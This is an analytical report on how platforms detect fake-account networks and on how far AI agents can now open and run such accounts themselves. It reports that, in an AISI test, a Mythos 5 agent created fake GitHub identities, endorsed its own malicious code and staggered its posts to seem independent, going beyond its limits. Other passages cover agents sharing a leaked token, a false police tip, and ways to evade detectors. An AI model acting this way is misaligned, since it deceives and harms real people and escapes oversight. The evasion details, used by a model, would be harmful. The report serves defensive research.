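Sim(i, j) = |A<sub>i</sub> ∩ A<sub>j</sub>| / |A<sub>i</sub> ∪ A<sub>j</sub>|

SynchroTrap measures the similarity of two accounts by dividing the number of matched actions by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts each log in 20 times a week from one address and 16 of those logins match, they have 24 distinct logins between them and a similarity of 16/24, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold and groups all accounts that these links connect. Facebook kept only groups of more than 200 accounts, because almost every member of groups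 that large turned out to be malicious.

Comparing only accounts that share an object makes the computation manageable. It also reflects the constraints on operators. Cao and colleagues argue that an operator's accounts act in loose synchrony because the operator has a limited number of machines and addresses, and because customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a certain date.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving over two million accounts.

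| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts found | Accounts that other systems had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 555,000 |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 523,000 |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 552,000 |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 164,000 |
| Uploading photographs | 29 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Facebook had no dedicated system for the last two activities, so there were no existing results for SynchroTrap's to overlap with. Security staff inspected a random sample of accounts and judged at least 99% of those for each activity to be malicious. The study doesn't estimate how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

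In the SynchroTrap study, Cao and colleagues also tested friendship-based ranking on a much larger network than Tuenti. When they ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendship graph, about 40% of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught through logins were at the very bottom of the ranking, as were about 15% of those caught through each of the other activities they checked. Others were in the middle or even near the top.

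Many of those higher-ranked accounts probably weren't Sybils. Staff classified 28.6% of the accounts caught installing rogue apps as fake and 64.3% as real people's accounts taken over through malware or deception. A hijacked account keeps its owner's friends, so its place in the graph looks genuine. All the published percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been tiny.

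### How far staggered timing helps an operator

An operator can evade SynchroTrap by spreading out the accounts' actions. If the two accounts above still logged in 20 times a week but at random times, about four logins would match by chance, giving a similarity of around 0.12. The lowest threshold Cao and colleagues used in their speed tests was 0.2, though Facebook's real thresholds are secret.

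They did prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one object without being caught, however many the operator controls. If the detection period contains *w* time windows, the limit is C(*w*, ⌊*w*/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half the windows. But this is far too high to matter in practice. For a week of one-hour windows, the periods they give as examples, it comes to about 2 × 10<sup>49</sup> accounts, and even for a single day it is 2.7 million. The true limit may be much lower, but the proof doesn't show that.

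The economic argument is more convincing, but it is weaker for the kind of network an inspector would be looking for. A seller who has promised 10,000 followers by Friday can't wait a month, and idle machines cost money. A covert agent project might have no such deadline, and software can keep hundreds of different schedules as easily as one.

### Judging an account by what surrounds it

In 2021, Xu and colleagues at Facebook described the company's Deep Entity Classification system, which uses a graph linking people, groups, photographs, posts, devices and internet addresses. They distinguish an account's direct features, such as its age or number of friends, from deep features, which describe the things connected to it. Deep features include the average age of a user's friends' accounts and the number of accounts registered from the same internet address.

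An operator can easily change how many friend requests its own account sends, but not how many the account's genuine friends send. The system therefore uses the features of neighbours up to two links away and ignores the account's own direct features. For each feature, it takes a random sample of at most 50 neighbours and summarises their values with averages, percentiles and similar statistics. This yields more than 20,000 features per account.

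Training a classifier on so many features takes more examples than people can label. So Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on tens of millions of rough labels from users' reports, simple rules and known attacks. The network learned to compress each account's features into 32 numbers. They then trained a second model on these numbers, using 240,000 accounts that staff had labelled by hand.

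Xu and colleagues estimate that abusive accounts would have made up 5.2% of active accounts without Facebook's detection system and made up 3.8% with it, a reduction of 27%. Facebook's other defences had already missed these accounts. Before the system launched, attackers had sometimes adapted to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues saw no sign of adaptation during the month they measured, but a patient operator could take longer than that to adapt.

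This approach also suits services whose users don't befriend one another. A cloud provider, for example, can't run SybilRank on its customers, but it can link them through shared devices, addresses and cards. However, many innocent people share these too. In the SynchroTrap study, most IP addresses had fewer than 100 active Facebook users in a day, but a few had more than 100,000.

For an inspector, Deep Entity Classification has other weaknesses. It has little data on accounts with little activity and few connections, which would include many accounts that an operator keeps in reserve. It also learned from accounts that had already attracted attention, for example by sending too many requests or linking to phishing sites. The first stage of training used a random sample of active, unflagged users as benign examples, and that sample could have included well-behaved Sybils. The system also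 cannot explain its decisions in a way that people can follow, so an inspector could not easily use a flag as evidence.

### Graph neural networks and text

A graph neural network learns from labelled examples how to combine information from neighbouring accounts. Each account starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as its age and activity. Each layer updates this list using the account's own numbers and those of its neighbours, with learned weights. After two layers, the list also reflects the neighbours' neighbours. SybilRank also passes numbers along links, but it uses a fixed formula, whereas a graph neural network might learn that sharing a device matters more than sharing a group.

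In related work at Facebook, *TIES* (2020) combines a learned description of an account's place in the graph with the sequence of its interactions over time, and lists fake-account detection among its uses. Xu and colleagues were also experimenting with graph neural networks for Deep Entity Classification. Early results suggested that these networks could be more accurate but would need much more computation.

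Simple graph neural networks have a form of the Renren problem. They blend an account's features with its neighbours', which works well when fakes link to fakes. But if a Sybil has 155 genuine friends and no fake ones, blending makes it look more genuine. The survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) covers a family of newer methods for graphs in which linked accounts are often of different kinds.

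Many detectors now also use what accounts write. A language model can turn a biography or a post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the detector adds these numbers to the account's other features. Two accounts that promote the same product in different words would then look alike. But an operator can also use a language model to give every account its own interests and style. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan warn that fakes with generated photographs, biographies and posts can get past traditional detection, and see this as a reason to rely more on the graph.

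### Whether benchmark scores carry over

Researchers often test a detector on accounts from the same graph it was trained on. The labels of the test accounts are hidden, but the detector was trained on their links. A stricter test uses a second graph that was not used in training. But Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note that some researchers create this second graph by splitting one network in two, so both halves have the same kinds of users, the same sign-up rules and perhaps the same operators.

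Fake accounts on the social network Tuenti were usually linked to other fakes, while most of those on Renren had no such links. A detector trained on Tuenti could learn to treat links between fakes as strong evidence, score very well on held-out Tuenti data, and then miss most of the fakes on Renren. Both networks are old, but the difference came from who may join and how, which still varies between services.

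The labels are also unreliable. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe a study that labelled accounts fake if they had been deleted after a certain period and real if they were still active. But people close accounts for many reasons, and the best fakes stay active. A detector that scores well on such data may recognise only the fakes that platforms already catch, but an inspector would care most about the ones they miss.

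Scores also depend on how common fakes are in the test. Xu and colleagues report that, on hard cases, Deep Entity Classification found 50% of abusive accounts when 95% of its flags were correct. Half the accounts in that test were abusive. If only 5% had been, the same settings would have produced about as many false alarms as correct flags. In production, at least 97% of flags were correct, but the 27% reduction implies that the system found only about a quarter of the abusive accounts that other defences had missed. Facebook presumably set a stricter threshold to protect genuine users.

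The most useful test of a detector for covert agent networks would be to train it on one company's data and try it on another's, with agent-run accounts that neither company had caught before. Privacy law and commercial secrecy make this hard to arrange, and someone would first have to create the accounts.

### What an agent can vary, and what stays shared

An AI agent can easily vary its wording, and it can stagger its timing if the project can wait. Matching wording and timing were useful signs of coordination when operators copied one message into a thousand accounts and ran them from a single script, but their absence is now weak evidence that accounts are independent. Friendships with real people take more effort because those people have to accept, though language models are good at conversation, which can help persuade them.

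Other links are harder to remove because removing them costs money or requires another person. Separate payment cards require separate cardholders or accounts, and the operator has to buy or rent separate devices. Better scheduling could have hidden the synchronised traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek's accounts, but not their shared payment methods.

A careful network can use residential proxies to give its accounts different home IP addresses, but the agents behind them may still depend on the same model and servers. If those failed, hundreds of accounts with quite different schedules might stop all activity in the same minute. A platform could look for this, although an outage at a large cloud company would also disrupt many unrelated customers.

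A network's objective is the hardest thing for it to hide when that objective is on the platform. Accounts that exist to promote one page must eventually promote it, and SynchroTrap could group them by that page even if they shared nothing else. A covert agent project may have no such target. One account might rent computing, another collect data and a third take freelance work, each on a different service, so that no company sees a common purpose. But the project still has to bring the results together somewhere. A cloud provider might notice forty customers with different payment cards and habits all sending data to one outside server, though it would first have to rule out innocent explanations, such as the customers all using the same backup software.

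## How far AI agents can get accounts on their own

Most fake accounts have relied on a person who bought the SIM cards, edited the passport or wrote the software that sent the friend requests. An AI agent that needed accounts would have to do this work itself or find someone to do it. It might fail because it lacks the skill, because the model refuses, or because a check requires something that software doesn't have, such as a face, an official record or money.

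Fraud controls that require a genuine identity document are likely to hold up longer against agents than controls that agents fail only because they lack skill or refuse to try. New models tend to be more skilful, and developers can train models not to refuse, but neither change makes a model eligible for a passport.

### The first tests, in 2023

ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, studied whether an AI agent could acquire resources, copy itself to other computers and adapt to obstacles. The group called this autonomous replication and adaptation. To run on another computer, an agent usually has to rent one, which means getting an account.

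In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave them 12 tasks. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) lists all 12. The simpler ones included finding a password in a set of files and listing the top BBC articles. Those closer to what an operator of fake accounts does included making a phone call through Twilio, creating a Bitcoin wallet, identifying a company's new employees and carrying out targeted phishing.

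The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models. They also expected that further training, even if unrelated to replication, could make the existing models much more competent.

A task can also sound closer to independence than it is. Creating a Bitcoin wallet needs nobody's permission because it just means generating a cryptographic key, but the wallet is empty until someone puts money in it.

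At the time, agents struggled even with ordinary websites. The survey reports that the best agent built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, completed 10.59% of the tasks in WebArena, a test that uses working websites of four common kinds. An agent at that level would probably have had trouble with a long registration form, even without any fraud controls.

### Better scores in controlled tests

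The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the RepliBench benchmark in April 2025. It divides self-replication into separate tasks, some of which involve identity checks. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over a similar period, models went from completing under 5% of hour-long software tasks to over 40%.

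These were controlled tests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

That weakness is similar to the problem of getting and keeping an account. A cloud provider may ask a new customer for a payment card and sometimes an identity document, and it can close the account later if something looks wrong. Even an agent that programs very well could fail the signup checks or lose the account afterward.

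The overall success rate also doesn't show how agents did on identity checks. If replication takes four steps, an agent that always fails the identity check but passes the other three could still average 75%, even though it would never complete all four, however often it retried. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each step would average less, but it would complete all four 13% of the time and could improve on that by retrying.

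### What a CAPTCHA tests

A CAPTCHA ("completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart") is a puzzle that software can set and mark but, in theory, can't solve. A correct answer shows that whoever was on the page could recognise the pictures or move the slider at that moment, but not who they are or how many other accounts they have. One person can solve forty CAPTCHAs in a morning, so even a CAPTCHA that no software could solve would only slow down a human operator with many accounts. It would be a bigger obstacle to an agent, which would have to hire people to solve it.

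*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of CAPTCHA in a web browser, with no real accounts involved. Some puzzles required dragging a piece into place, clicking objects in order, or counting. The best agents scored 53.3 percentage points below people, so they passed at most 46.7% of the puzzles.

The benchmark also measures how many steps of thought and movement each puzzle takes. Longer puzzles give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a ten-step puzzle about 60% of the time. But long puzzles are also tedious for people, and some will give up.

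An agent that fails most CAPTCHAs can still get through, because websites have to allow more than one attempt for people who make mistakes. If it passes one CAPTCHA in three, it would pass at least once in five independent attempts 87% of the time, unless the site cut it off sooner.

These results date from May 2025, and the models in use by late 2026 are much stronger. In February 2026, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* proposed puzzles based on a "cognitive gap" between people and agents that operate a screen. Such puzzles could help while the gap lasts, but they also have to be easy for people with poor eyesight or an old phone.

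An agent that solves the puzzle may still be detectable from how it moves the pointer, as agents were on other tasks in Wang and colleagues' study.

### Registering accounts on GitHub

In July 2026 AISI learned by accident that an agent could open accounts on the live internet. The institute was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find protected data inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

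AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
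| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table isn't a fair comparison of the models. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI hasn't established that the two named models worked under the same conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single run.

In that run, an agent using Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise. It tried to get malicious code accepted into the project, which was on GitHub, a code-sharing site. AISI says the agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in.

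Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which says that this agent created a GitHub account and then a second one, which it used to pose as another person endorsing the code. No one told it to do this, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. AISI had supplied the computer, the internet connection and the budget for running the model.

The Hacker News reports that the agent failed GitHub's CAPTCHA at first and wasn't shown one on a later attempt, so it doesn't seem to have got in by solving one. When a site shows CAPTCHAs only to suspicious visitors, an agent that looks ordinary may never have to solve one.

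The 122 runs can't be used to calculate a success rate for registration, because most agents had no reason to open an account. Their task was to get into the simulated network, and the great majority of runs went as AISI intended.

### What stopped the agent

People stopped the attack on the project. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment and issued a warning. The agent denied the accusation from its first account and posted support from its second. According to the summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, it delayed the second post by a few minutes so that the two accounts would look independent. The first account then thanked the second, but the maintainer still refused the code.

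Another obstacle was GitHub's practice of holding back the automatic checks on a newcomer's code until someone on the project approves them. The Hacker News reports that nobody did. This control works whether or not the newcomer is a person, because it relies on the account's lack of history. An older account with accepted contributions might not have met the same obstacle.

In hindsight, the two accounts look easy to connect because both were new and both defended the same code within minutes. But automated systems look for much larger groups. Facebook's SynchroTrap, for example, kept only groups of more than 200 accounts.

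It is unclear whether GitHub noticed either account on its own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says GitHub suspended the account the agent had created. But AISI told the company about the activity before publishing its report, so the suspension doesn't show that GitHub's fraud controls would have found the account without the warning.

AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action, when it noticed data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. This traffic hid the agent's location from GitHub but was conspicuous to AISI, which was running the agent. An inspector with access to a project's network might also notice such traffic, though a covert project would be unlikely to report it.

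The attempt lasted about 34 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a summary of later reports by Anthropic and AISI, the run ended because the agent used up its budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. The agent was still pressing the maintainers at that point.

An agent can keep up at least two personas for a day and a half, though not convincingly enough to persuade a wary programmer. Keeping forty accounts in good standing for a year would be a different task, because the agent would have to remember what each persona had said and recover accounts when a platform challenged them.

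### Several agents with one account

In another of the ten runs, an agent left a working access token for a GitHub account in a public place and left instructions on how to share the account politely. Agents in three other runs found the token and used it, according to The Hacker News. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from a different company.

Several agents were using one account, which is the reverse of a Sybil attack. Counting accounts would have underestimated the number of agents, and a check for one operator behind many accounts would have found nothing. GitHub could perhaps have noticed that one token was in use on several machines at once, but programmers' automated tools often use tokens that way too.

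### Refusal by the model

AI companies train their models to decline some harmful requests, and many add separate filters to block what the model lets through. AISI had switched off the filters against cyber misuse but left Mythos 5's training in place, and the training didn't stop the agent. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had previously been unclear that such an instruction was necessary.

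Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record reports that at one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering. It then resumed its summary, and Mythos 5 continued the attack throughout.

The agent may have behaved this way partly because the task was almost impossible. In several runs, including the GitHub one, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. But AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

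In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how what the agent had just read affected its decisions. Its researchers replayed the record of the GitHub run many times and let the model continue from different points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

| Model and starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before the attack | Began it in 83% of replays |
| The same, with a note in its reasoning that real people might be harmed | Began it in 13% |
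| Three newer Anthropic models, before the attack | Began it in 0% to 13% |
| Mythos 5, during the attack | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| The same, with the record edited to show that the developers were real | Stopped by itself in 5% |

Reminding the model about real people made a large difference before the attack but almost none once it was under way. Anthropic suggests that the model had a kind of momentum. AISI's analysis found that Mythos 5 often wrongly argued that its target was simulated, but never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and continued anyway.

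The newer models' lower rates are encouraging, but AISI noted that those models more often mentioned that they might be in a test. If they behaved better only because they suspected a test, the improvement wouldn't carry over to real use. In the replays, the newer models also continued from text that Mythos 5 had written, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the websites' responses.

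The figure of nine runs in 43 is not a general rate of misbehaviour. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 earlier evaluation runs and found three incidents against real organisations. That isn't a general rate either, because many of those runs probably gave the model little opportunity to reach one.

A specific instruction may work better than general training. In another test in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide through their public web form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* says the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms. The case shows that even a small model can complete a live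 form unaided, but there is no report that it broke the ban on creating accounts.

Model refusals are a weaker obstacle to creating Sybil accounts than to carrying out an obvious attack. Opening an account for a user is an ordinary task for an assistant. A model that handles only one account has no information about its operator's thirty-nine others, so it would have no reason to refuse.

A covert agent project that trains its own model decides what the model will refuse, but if it rents one, the provider can see the requests and close the account. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, the generally available model closely related to Mythos 5, would have flagged the GitHub behaviour immediately. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 goes to invited customers without the classifiers built into Fable 5. Those customers have to be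 trustworthy, because the classifiers aren't there to catch misuse.

### Phone numbers, payments and identity checks

A basic GitHub account is free and doesn't require a passport or a bank card. The July runs therefore show that an agent can get through a sign-up process with few identity checks, but not whether it could open an account at a bank or at a cloud provider that verifies its customers.

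Phone verification is probably the next easiest step. Buying a code from an activation service is an ordinary online purchase, which seems well within the abilities of an agent that can register on GitHub, though the agent needs a little money to start with. The 2023 task of making a call through Twilio tested whether an agent could use a phone service, not whether it could get a number that a platform that checks for fake accounts would accept.

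Money limits an agent acting alone far more than one with a sponsor. A rogue agent that starts with no money would have to earn, borrow or steal enough for its first payment, while a covert project could give its agent a budget. But however skilled the agent is, the bank or card company handling the payment would have a record of whoever supplied the money.

Identity checks are harder to test realistically. In a simulation, researchers can see whether an agent understands what the check requires and produces a suitable file, but not whether the file would pass a real company's comparison with official records. Testing this on a company without its consent would be fraud. A bank or cloud provider could instead invite researchers to try its sign-up process and publish the number of attempts, the share that succeeded, how much help the agents had from people, and how many accounts were still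 open after a month. These results would be far more useful to an inspector than another average score on replication.

An agent that can't pass an identity check could still pay a person to complete it. The agent would have to find, instruct and pay that person, which mostly takes language skills and money. The GitHub agent failed to persuade a maintainer who had good reason to distrust it, but someone looking for paid work may ask fewer questions.

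## Agent-run account networks found so far

The GitHub agent in AISI's exercise maintained two accounts for a day and a half. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two private companies in Israel had used AI agents to run whole networks of fake accounts. US officials and researchers cited in Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) said the campaigns were relatively crude and were among the first known cases in which agents built on Chinese models handled nearly all of an influence campaign.

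In The Indian Express's version of the story, the officials, who spoke anonymously, and the researchers said that hundreds of agents had themselves opened the accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post about politics. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating a fake account. Few details of the Chinese campaign have been published. IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, has described its own activity, and Meta has described the Iranian network, but neither description quite matches what the officials said.

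### IntelEye's purchased accounts

According to Ynet, veterans of the spyware maker NSO founded the Tel Aviv company IntelEye in 2023. Co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company bought about 10,000 social media accounts and that agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek ran about 1,000 of them. The agents replied to posts and videos about Israel's coming election and tried to start conversations with other users. Some agents supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and others opposed him. Sellek said the model chose the topics and wording without direct human involvement.

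If Sellek is right, the AI decided what the accounts talked about, but the company bought the accounts. His version seems more reliable than the officials' on this point, because he was in a position to know and buying 10,000 fake accounts reflects badly on his company. The officials may have been thinking of the Chinese or Iranian campaign, or summarising several campaigns together. The difference matters because whoever registered the accounts had already dealt with the sign-up checks, so IntelEye's agents showed only that they could use accounts someone else had obtained.

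Sellek called the activity a defensive experiment to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots*. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with an experiment, but also with an attempt to stir up arguments. Sellek conceded that the company should have told the platforms. He also said the accounts had limited success in engaging users, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

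Both US intelligence and the social media companies noticed the campaign, but nobody has said publicly which signal revealed it. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that it appeared to be a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and that Meta's automated systems had removed most of them. Meta can only remove accounts on its own services, and it is unclear from the reports how many of the 10,000 were there or whether Meta removed them before the agents had posted anything. Early removals could partly explain why only a tenth of the accounts were ever active. The dates are also uncertain, since The Indian Express places the campaign in the summer and Ynet says it attracted attention at the start of the year.

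### Two descriptions of an Iranian network

The officials were especially concerned about the Iranian campaign. They said agents had created accounts posing as ordinary Americans in major cities, and that nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts in the first half of 2026.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, evidently describes the same network. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, which had about 79,400 followers between them. The accounts claimed to belong to activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme pages and tagged real journalists and politicians.

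Meta describes a much smaller role for AI, saying only that it generated some of the content and attributing the rest of the work to "operators". Axios judged in *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* that the tactics weren't especially novel. The operators also sent direct messages to politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, but a Meta spokesperson said none of the attempts succeeded.

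Two or three people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the network's size isn't evidence that it needed agents. But Meta sees only what accounts do on its own services. Intelligence agencies may have had information from the operators' computers, or known about more accounts on other platforms, so both descriptions could be true. The details public so far are much stronger evidence that AI made the memes than that agents decided what the accounts did each day.

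Meta says it found the network through an internal investigation but doesn't say what prompted the investigation. The operators connected only through proxies and hosting companies in the United States and Canada. This hid their location, but a graphic designer in Atlanta who always connects from a hosting company's network would look unusual. Meta doesn't say whether this pattern helped expose them.

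The follower count is weak evidence of a large audience because it counts accounts, some of which may themselves be fake. Meta described the network's reach to Axios as "moderate".

### Comments written by a model

Meta's report also covers a commercial operation in Israel that probably ran influence campaigns for several clients. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Facebook Pages. The operation appears to be separate from IntelEye, although Ynet mentions them together, which could suggest they are the same. The Times of Israel treats them as separate, and IntelEye's accounts discussed Israeli politics, whereas this operation targeted audiences in France, Britain, Australia, Iran, Togo and several other countries.

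The operators called their method "Mother-Child". A small number of main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations or activists. Clusters of automated accounts made the main accounts' posts look popular by adding comments that an AI company's model wrote to suit each post. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts.

The model wrote the comments, but Meta doesn't say whether it also selected which posts to comment on and when. If ordinary software did that, the network was automated, but its accounts were not run by AI agents in the sense used here. Meta describes the network as a move from using AI as a writing tool to using it as infrastructure, which seems to fit either case.

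The comments had to appear under the main accounts' posts no matter how much they varied, so a system like SynchroTrap could have grouped the commenting accounts by that shared target. Meta says only that it found the network while investigating suspected activity in the region.

### Half a million accounts with nothing to say

The largest network of fake accounts in Meta's report seems to have involved no AI agents. Its operators, working mostly from Pakistan, used scripts to create about 575,000 Facebook accounts in bursts and left nearly all of them idle. Meta thinks the plan was to let the accounts age, and that one group may have created them for another to use.

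Idle accounts give a platform little to examine, but the names of these accounts were a clue. A program had assembled the names in Hindi script without following the rules of Hindi, and some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants, which Meta compares to naming someone "SSSSS KKKKK". The names and other signals from registration exposed the accounts before anyone had used them.

A language model could have supplied half a million ordinary Hindi names for very little money, so the clearest published signal would disappear if the next operator took slightly more care. The bursts of registrations would be harder to avoid, because spreading them out takes time. At 100 new accounts a day, making 575,000 would take almost 16 years. But a covert agent project might need only a few hundred accounts, which it could register at that rate in less than a week.

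Another network in the report had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages and used AI-made pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. AI made the pictures easy to produce, but the operators still ran a disproportionate number of the accounts from a small number of devices. They also put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track which ones worked.

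### Meta's claim that its defences still work

Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some way that Meta could identify. Meta says it can still find such networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, because AI can't easily disguise all of these at once. It also says it has not yet seen threat actors use AI agents on a large scale, and that its advantage probably won't last indefinitely.

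The report contains some support for this. One Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept separate staff and devices for each of its brands, used proxies and held accounts in reserve, but Meta still found it. A Russian network registered its accounts with phone numbers from the places where its invented people supposedly lived. A simple comparison of number and location would miss this, but the network was still caught. Meta says AI has not automated the whole process of fraud, partly because criminals still have to set up convincing financial entities and launder the money.

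But Meta bases its confidence on networks that it caught, and outsiders can't tell which defences caught them. Of the nine separate influence operations that Meta summarises as case studies, it credits three discoveries to its own investigations and one to information from OpenAI, and it doesn't say how it found the other five. Meta has good reason to withhold these details, since naming a signal would help the next operator avoid it, but this means the claim rests largely on Meta's word.

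### A dating network found by the model's provider

AI companies also have useful records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic discovered because the operator, which it calls GTG-15001, was using its model, Claude. NDTV Profit describes the operator as a China-based app studio that used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and generated about 2.36 million messages.

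That comes to about 94 messages per person contacted, and 36 a day per persona. A keen dating-app user could send 36 messages a day, so the volume from any single persona might not have looked suspicious.

The operator instructed the model never to reveal that it was automated, to deflect requests for calls and photographs, and to lead each victim through a fixed series of stages. Within those stages, the model chose its own words. If Sellek's description is accurate, IntelEye's agents had more freedom than these personas.

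The studio hired gig workers for live video calls. They also followed victims back on social media, which made the profiles look more genuine. There was one worker for every three AI personas, so the studio needed almost 1,600 people if that ratio held throughout. The workers were reassuring victims, not passing a bank's identity check, but their use shows that an operator can hire large numbers of people to appear on live video, though each of them is also a possible witness.

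The studio owned the dating apps, so it could create as many profiles as it liked, but it had to disguise its activity from the app stores and the AI companies. The apps behaved differently while Apple's and Google's stores were reviewing them. To reach the AI models, the studio went through Chinese resellers and proxies, rotated its access and divided the work among several AI companies. As in the distillation case, the accounts it needed most were those at the model providers.

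NDTV Profit doesn't report what first drew Anthropic's attention. Once investigators were looking, they could read the operator's instructions to the model, which revealed far more than anything on a dating profile. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies.

This kind of discovery depends on the operator renting a model from a company that monitors its use. The campaigns in the Times report used open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No provider would see the instructions given to a model run that way. The same would apply to a covert project that ran its own model.

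### Moltbook's 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, shows how quickly accounts multiply when a site has almost no controls. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found that they belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

Wiz, a security company, learned this because the site had left its database open to the public. Wiz alerted the site's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and the last repair was in place a little over three hours later. The site could have counted the owners at any time, since its records linked each agent to an owner.

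The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple script could have created millions. It also had no way to check that an agent was an AI, and people could post as agents. Gal Nagli of Wiz called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The average of 88 may be misleading. If one owner had registered a million agents, the others would have had about 30 each. One person could also have registered as several owners, so there may have been fewer than 17,000 people. The records also don't show who controlled each account. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) notes that there were few reliable signs of whether an account belonged to an agent, a person or an impersonator. The open database also exposed agents' login tokens, and anyone who took one could act as that agent.

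Many people who owned agents on Moltbook had no reason to hide, because the site invited them to bring their agents. It is therefore a poor model of a covert network. It is more useful as a warning against relying on account counts, because one could infer very little from its 1.5 million accounts about how many agents were active or how much any of them decided for itself.

### Buying fake engagement to test the platforms

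None of these cases shows what share of fake accounts a platform misses. Measuring that requires starting with accounts already known to be fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, has done this regularly since 2019 by buying fake engagement and then checking what the platforms remove.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers opened 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and then paid ten sellers for followers, likes, comments, shares and views. They identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered the engagement and checked five weeks later whether they still existed.

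| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Purchased engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The report gives two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, removing an account often left its likes and comments in place, which may also explain the odd result for Bluesky.

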